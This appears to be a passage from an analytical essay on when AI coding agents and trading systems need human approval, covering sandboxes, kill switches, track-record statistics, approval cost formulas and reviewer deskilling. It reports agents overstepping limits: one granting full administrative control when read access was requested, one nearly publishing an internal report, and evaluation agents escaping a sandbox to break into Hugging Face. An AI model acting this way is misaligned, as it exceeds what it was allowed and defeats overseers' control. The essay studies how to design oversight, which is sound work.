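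Harm from a coding agent can't be measured in a single unit. Among the incidents that Anthropic says its reviewer prevented, one agent was about to publish an internal report on a public website, and another tried to grant full administrative control when the user had asked for permission to read billing data. Anthropic grades severity from 0, for an easily undone mistake confined to the user's workspace, to 10, for something like leaking a company's entire source code. The scale helps to rank incidents, but software can't add up a leaked report and a deleted database and stop the agent at a set total. A firm can still count particular things, such as deletions or the amount of data an agent sends out.

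Orders to a stock exchange pass through a broker, who can check all of them in one place. A coding agent can cause harm by changing files, sending data, starting programs or altering settings in a cloud account. A sandbox partly recreates the single checkpoint by forcing actions with outside effects through one point. It has to cover every route out, and it doesn't prevent harm inside the sandbox, such as the loss of files the agent is allowed to edit. The sandbox can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the independent evaluator METR.

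The two kinds of work also differ in how far people can repair a mistake. A trading firm can close an unwanted position, though usually at a loss. A programmer can often undo a bad edit with almost no effort by restoring an earlier version of the file. But if the agent deletes data that nobody has backed up, the data may be gone for good, and if it publishes customers' addresses, nobody can undo the disclosure once people have seen them. A rule that treats all of an agent's actions alike will therefore be too strict for edits or too loose for publication.

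Coding agents are also harder to test. A trading firm can test an algorithm on the kind of order it will later handle, even if the market changes. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, contrast ordinary software, whose responses programmers mostly write in advance, with agents that choose what to do as they work. They propose a "behavioral envelope", a set of limits on what an application may do, enforced by separate software. A firm could use one to stop an agent from reading customer data or publishing code without approval. Like an order limit, the envelope works without anyone predicting each step. People still have to think of the limits, and the missing rules in Yang and colleagues' test show how easily they leave one out.

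### Whether a kill switch or a rollback would work

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that two familiar safeguards, automatic kill switches and rollbacks, may fail for agents. An automatic kill switch needs a trigger specified in advance, but agents often face situations that nobody foresaw. A rollback works only if the system can return to a safe earlier state, which some actions make impossible.

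The argument about kill switches is strongest for harm that happens in one step. If an agent uploads a password to a public site, stopping it a second later doesn't help. Repeated harm is easier to catch. In another incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop programs across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster. A limit of 20 such actions would have stopped it without anyone needing to know why it was doing this. A person can also press a kill switch for a reason nobody anticipated, if they notice the problem in time.

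Rollbacks work well for some of a coding agent's actions and not at all for the rest. A firm can make more actions reversible by having the agent work on a copy of a database, or by moving deleted files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days. This takes some storage and effort but doesn't interrupt the agent.

Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that oversight can be so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of using an agent, which is that it works on its own. This warning fits the practice of approving every command, but it applies less to automatic review. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. That figure doesn't show whether the work was better or how much more of it developers finished.

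The law gives only limited help. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's oversight duty falls mainly on the suppliers of high-risk systems, and that the Act doesn't clearly require the organisations using those systems to implement the more complex oversight measures. Many agents will not count as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

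### What record would justify more autonomy

More than 100 researchers, company employees and officials from 13 countries contributed to a different proposal, which followed a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. They recommended that people keep making decisions at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, and relax the approval requirements only as an agent demonstrates reliability. This addresses the objection that oversight removes an agent's value, because an agent needs fewer approvals as its record grows. But the proposal doesn't specify how long or how good that record should be.

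Statistics give a rough minimum. If an agent has made no serious errors so far, then for 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below a chosen level:

*actions without a serious error ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable error rate*

A firm that would accept one serious error in 10,000 actions needs to see about 30,000 actions without one to be 95% confident that an agent meets that standard. An agent that takes 500 actions a day would reach that number in 60 working days. This assumes that the actions are independent and resemble the agent's future work, and both assumptions are optimistic. For example, thousands of successful file edits are not evidence that an agent can safely change a live database.

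The firm should therefore keep a separate record for each kind of action, though the records for dangerous actions will take much longer to build. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents on its public platform, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent would need 3.75 million actions to reach 30,000 irreversible ones, which would take about 30 years at 500 actions each working day. A company running 1,000 agents could reach the same number in eight working days, but only by combining the records of agents that may be doing quite different jobs.

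Model changes also make it hard to build a track record. Anthropic's automatic reviewer ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model in March 2026, and the version that Yang and colleagues tested later that year ran on Sonnet 5. A firm that starts a new record with each model might never finish one, but if it carries the old record over, it is relying on evidence about a different system. A reasonable compromise is to repeat a fixed set of tests on the new model and restore some approval requirements until that model has its own record.

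User approvals are a poor way to count errors, given how many dangerous commands the paid testers approved. A firm could instead have a specialist examine a random sample of completed actions, with enough time to work out what each one did. By the same formula, 300 actions without a serious error would show only that the rate of serious errors was probably below 1 percent. A sample of that size is large enough to reveal an agent that often makes serious errors, but far too small to justify giving an agent unsupervised access to a production database.

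Most firms will not be able to collect a sufficient record for irreversible actions soon, but they may not need one. If 0.8 percent of its actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would ask for approval four times, and a person could examine four requests properly. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This approval process depends on software recognising irreversible actions before they happen, whereas the 0.8 percent figure comes from Claude's classification of actions that agents had already chosen.

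## When human approval is worth its cost: a calculation

A person can properly examine four irreversible actions a day, but approving 10,000 orders a day would occupy ten people. Between these extremes, a firm has to compare what approval prevents with what it costs. The model below is only illustrative, with invented figures. Approving each decision pays when:

*q × p × L > c + d*

Here p is the chance that a decision contains a serious fault, L is the loss the fault would cause, and q is the share of such faults that the reviewer catches. The review itself costs c. Waiting costs d, which includes the profit lost when the reviewer refuses sound orders by mistake.

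Without approval, the loss depends on how fast the system loses money and how soon someone stops it:

*L = rate of loss × time to detect and stop it, up to a maximum of K*

K is the most the system can lose before software stops it. A limit that no software enforces, like the one on Knight's 33 Account, does not count.

### A three-dollar review

Suppose one order in 100,000 has a fault that loses $10,000 a second. Staff need 500 seconds to notice and stop it, so the loss, L, is $5 million. At Knight's average rate of loss, a firm would lose that much in half a minute. A review takes 30 seconds of a person's time, which costs $2 at $240 an hour, and the delay costs another $1 on average.

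Without approval, faults cost the firm an average of $50 per order. A reviewer who catches half of them saves an average of $25 per order, and each review costs $3, so approval is worth its cost.

If software stops the system after it has lost $50,000, faults cost only 50 cents per order. Approval then saves 25 cents per order, so it no longer pays for itself. With these figures, approval pays for itself only if the loss limit is above $600,000.

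Approval can also cost more than it saves when the reviewer is overloaded. With no cap and a reviewer who catches only 5 percent of faults, approval saves $2.50 per order but costs $3. Dropping it would save the firm 50 cents per order, but faults would still cost an average of $50 per order. The firm should not trade this way unless its average order earns more than that.

A cap has its own cost, because it sometimes blocks sound orders. If it blocks one sound order in 1,000, and each blocked order costs an average of $200 in lost profit and staff time, the cap adds 20 cents per order.

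| Arrangement | Loss from faults | Cost of checks | Total per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no approval | $50.00 | $0 | $50.00 |
| Approval, reviewer catches 50% | $25.00 | $3.00 | $28.00 |
| Approval, reviewer catches 5% | $47.50 | $3.00 | $50.50 |
| $50,000 cap | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.70 |
| Cap and approval, reviewer catches 50% | $0.25 | $3.20 | $3.45 |

The cap would cost more than approval alone only if it blocked more than about one sound order in seven. That threshold would be much lower if each blocked order cost thousands of dollars instead of $200.

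### Reviewing only some orders

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a similar rule for factories in his book *Out of the Crisis*, as Michel Baudin's blog (2017) recounts. For example, if inspecting a part costs $1 and missing a defective one costs $100, the factory should inspect every part when more than 1 percent are defective, and otherwise none. Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology at a manufacturer, found that several real cases followed the rule. In some, the process never improved enough for the factory to stop inspecting every part.

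Deming's rule applies to a factory that continuously monitors its process and keeps out any batch made while something was wrong. Trading faults often come in such batches, as when Knight's router sent millions of bad orders in one morning. A firm can therefore do better by applying the formula separately to groups of orders. Suppose that software can flag 1 percent of orders, such as unusually large ones or those sent just after an update, and that these contain half of all serious faults. One in 2,000 flagged orders then has a serious fault, so human approval is worth $12.50 per flagged order, even with the $50,000 cap.

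*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives another reason for partial review. In its conceptual model, errors in unreviewed actions spread to later actions, so each unreviewed action becomes more dangerous as the firm reviews fewer actions. In one example, the expected harm from an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it. The firm would review no actions under Deming's rule, but about a fifth of them under this model.

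Reviewing every action can be less safe than reviewing only the riskiest ones. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a person reviewing 125 coding-agent actions. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then became steadily less reliable until they caught only a fifth of dangerous actions. When the reviewer had to check every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones went ahead. When software sent the reviewer only the 64 percent of actions it rated riskiest, 42 percent of the dangerous ones went ahead. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the best share to review in practice is unknown.

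The answer also depends on the reviewer's skill. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests AI agents for business use, initially assumed that human review succeeds 90 percent of the time. Lowering that to 80 percent raised the average share of cases that people had to review by 23 percentage points, to 76 percent.

### Who really decides

A reviewer's catch rate depends on how carefully they choose to check, but the formula treats it as fixed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a manager and a subordinate can each make an effort to learn which of several projects is best. The manager chooses the project if they learn the answer, and otherwise approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could be disastrous.

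*manager's expected gain = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of the manager's effort*

E is the chance that the manager learns the answer, and e is the chance that the subordinate does. B is the value of the manager's preferred project, and α is the fraction of that value the manager can expect when the subordinate chooses. If E is 30 percent and e is 50 percent, the manager makes the choice 30 percent of the time and the subordinate makes it 35 percent of the time. The subordinate then has more real authority, even though the manager can overrule any proposal.

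Closer supervision gives the manager more control but discourages the subordinate, whose effort matters less if the manager is likely to decide anyway. Aghion and Tirole conclude that managers should delegate a decision when it matters little to them or when they can trust the subordinate. They also show that overload and urgency shift real authority to the subordinate, because the manager has less time to investigate.

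Like the overloaded manager, a person who must approve thousands of orders has the formal right to refuse but little real control. The argument about discouragement applies less well to a trading algorithm, which does not try less hard after a refusal. It could apply to the researchers who design the algorithm.

Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", where the subordinate starts a project without approval and the manager can stop it later, at a cost. Human monitoring with a kill switch works this way. It is reasonable if the firm can afford the losses that occur before someone uses the switch.

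In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) replace the manager's investigation with an AI system that sometimes learns the best option without effort. The person still has to work to find a good option, and works less when the AI has the final say. The person also works less as the AI improves, whoever has the final say, because the AI is more likely to supply an answer anyway.

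As an example, suppose the best option is worth $100 to an organisation and the person's preferred option is worth $80. In a simple version of the model, a person working without AI always finds the $80 option. If an AI with the final say finds the best option 30 percent of the time, the person's chance of finding the other one falls to 70 percent:

*0.3 × $100 + 0.7 × 0.7 × $80 ≈ $69*

The organisation would be better off without this AI. If the AI finds the best option 90 percent of the time, the person makes almost no effort, but the organisation gets about $91.

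Athey and colleagues conclude that the AI should have the final say if it is reliable enough or if the person's interests differ too much from the organisation's, and that otherwise the person should. An organisation might even choose a less reliable AI than it could get, so that people keep putting in effort. These results are theoretical, and the model includes no data on how much less effort people actually make.

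In the approval formula, this means q may fall when p does. If a better trading system halves the number of faults and the reviewer, seeing fewer of them, catches 30 percent instead of 50, the value of approval falls from $25 to $7.50 per order. The firm still gains, because the faults that get through cost it $17.50 per order instead of $25. Near the break-even point, though, a small change in the ability of the person or the AI can change which choice is best, as *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds in a related model.

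### Conditions for more autonomy

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes conditions under which AI systems that write, protect and test software should act with less approval. Each condition changes at least one term of the formula.

| Condition | Effect on the formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People can quickly undo the action | Lowers L | Blocking an internet address for an hour |
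| An independent check can catch the fault | Lowers p | Tests that new code must pass |
| The decision cannot wait for a competent review | Raises d or lowers q | Cancelling a stale quote |
| Requests are too numerous for careful review | Lowers q | Sorting security alerts |
| Delay helps an attacker | Raises d | Isolating a computer that is leaking data |

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important condition. For urgent actions, a responsible person decides in advance what the system may do alone. Any other action must wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the system may not take it. This last rule matters because urgency can make approval too expensive without making the action any safer. For example, a large, irreversible payment that can't wait 30 seconds for approval should probably not happen.

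An independent check needs to make different mistakes from the system it checks. Ghanem suggests measuring this with a ratio:

*share of the system's own faults that the check misses ÷ share of faults from other sources that it misses*

A ratio of 1 means that the check is independent. Suppose an automatic check misses 10 percent of the faults that testers plant. If it is independent, it reduces serious faults in the trading example from one order in 100,000 to one in a million. Without a cap, human approval would then be worth $2.50 per order, which is less than it costs. But if the check uses the same AI model as the trading system and misses 40 percent of that system's faults, the ratio is 4 and approval is worth $10 per order, which is more than it costs.

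Human reviewers can lose their independence too if they see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view, so Ghanem recommends that they record a judgement first. The framework is untested. One of its main claims, which Ghanem offers as a hypothesis, is that auditing a sample catches more faults than approving every action at high volume.

### Costs and risks outside the formula

So far, L has included only the firm's own losses. Suppose a capped fault costs the firm $50,000 but also moves prices and costs other traders $1 million. Approval would cost $3 per order and prevent $5.25 of harm, but only 25 cents of that harm would have fallen on the firm. Fines or compensation could make the firm take the other traders' losses into account.

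The formula also covers one firm at a time, so it leaves out the danger that many similar systems sell at once and drive prices down, even though each stays within its own cap.

Some harms, such as the publication of customers' home addresses, have no obvious price. A firm can still calculate how much preventing such a harm would have to be worth to justify human approval. If one action in 100,000 has a fault, a reviewer catches half of the faults and each review costs $3, approval is worth its cost when preventing the harm is worth more than $600,000. Managers may find it easier to judge whether it is worth that much than to put an exact price on privacy.

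The chance of a fault is usually the hardest term to estimate. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, multiply the chance of a failure, the chance that it causes harm and the size of the harm. Applying this to Knight's loss, they infer a 98 percent chance of failure each time the firm installed software. That can't be right, because almost every installation would then have led to a disaster. They mistook the loss in one disaster for the average loss per installation. Knight's failure shows how large L can be but is little help in estimating p.

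A cap makes this uncertainty less important. In the trading example without a cap, the firm would need about 2.5 million orders without a serious fault to be 95 percent confident that approval isn't worth its cost. With a $50,000 cap, it would need only about 25,000.

### Keeping reviewers in practice

The formula also values each approval separately, so it omits the possibility that reviewing may keep people able to catch faults later. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much practice to give its reviewers. A better automatic checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker works, so the organisation gives its reviewers less practice. In the paper's invented example, an organisation with an excellent checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5 percent when it first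 fails. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 percent.

This would matter to the trading firm if the cap stopped working. L would return to $5 million, raising the value of approval to $37.50 per order with a reviewer who catches 75 percent of faults, but only to $10.75 with one who catches 21.5 percent.

The evidence that people lose skills this way is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies without AI before and after their clinics introduced it for other examinations. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4 percent after. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall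 significantly.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss.

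Some industries require practice without waiting for better evidence. Gan and Gan report that US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep their active status. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats such practice as an investment because keeping workers involved can reduce output now but builds the skill they need when AI fails.

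In the trading example, ordinary approvals would give reviewers little practice at catching serious faults, because a reviewer who checked 500 orders a day would see one about every 200 working days. A firm could instead plant faults in practice orders, which would also let it measure q. At $2 per review, 100 practice orders a week would cost about $10,000 a year for each reviewer.
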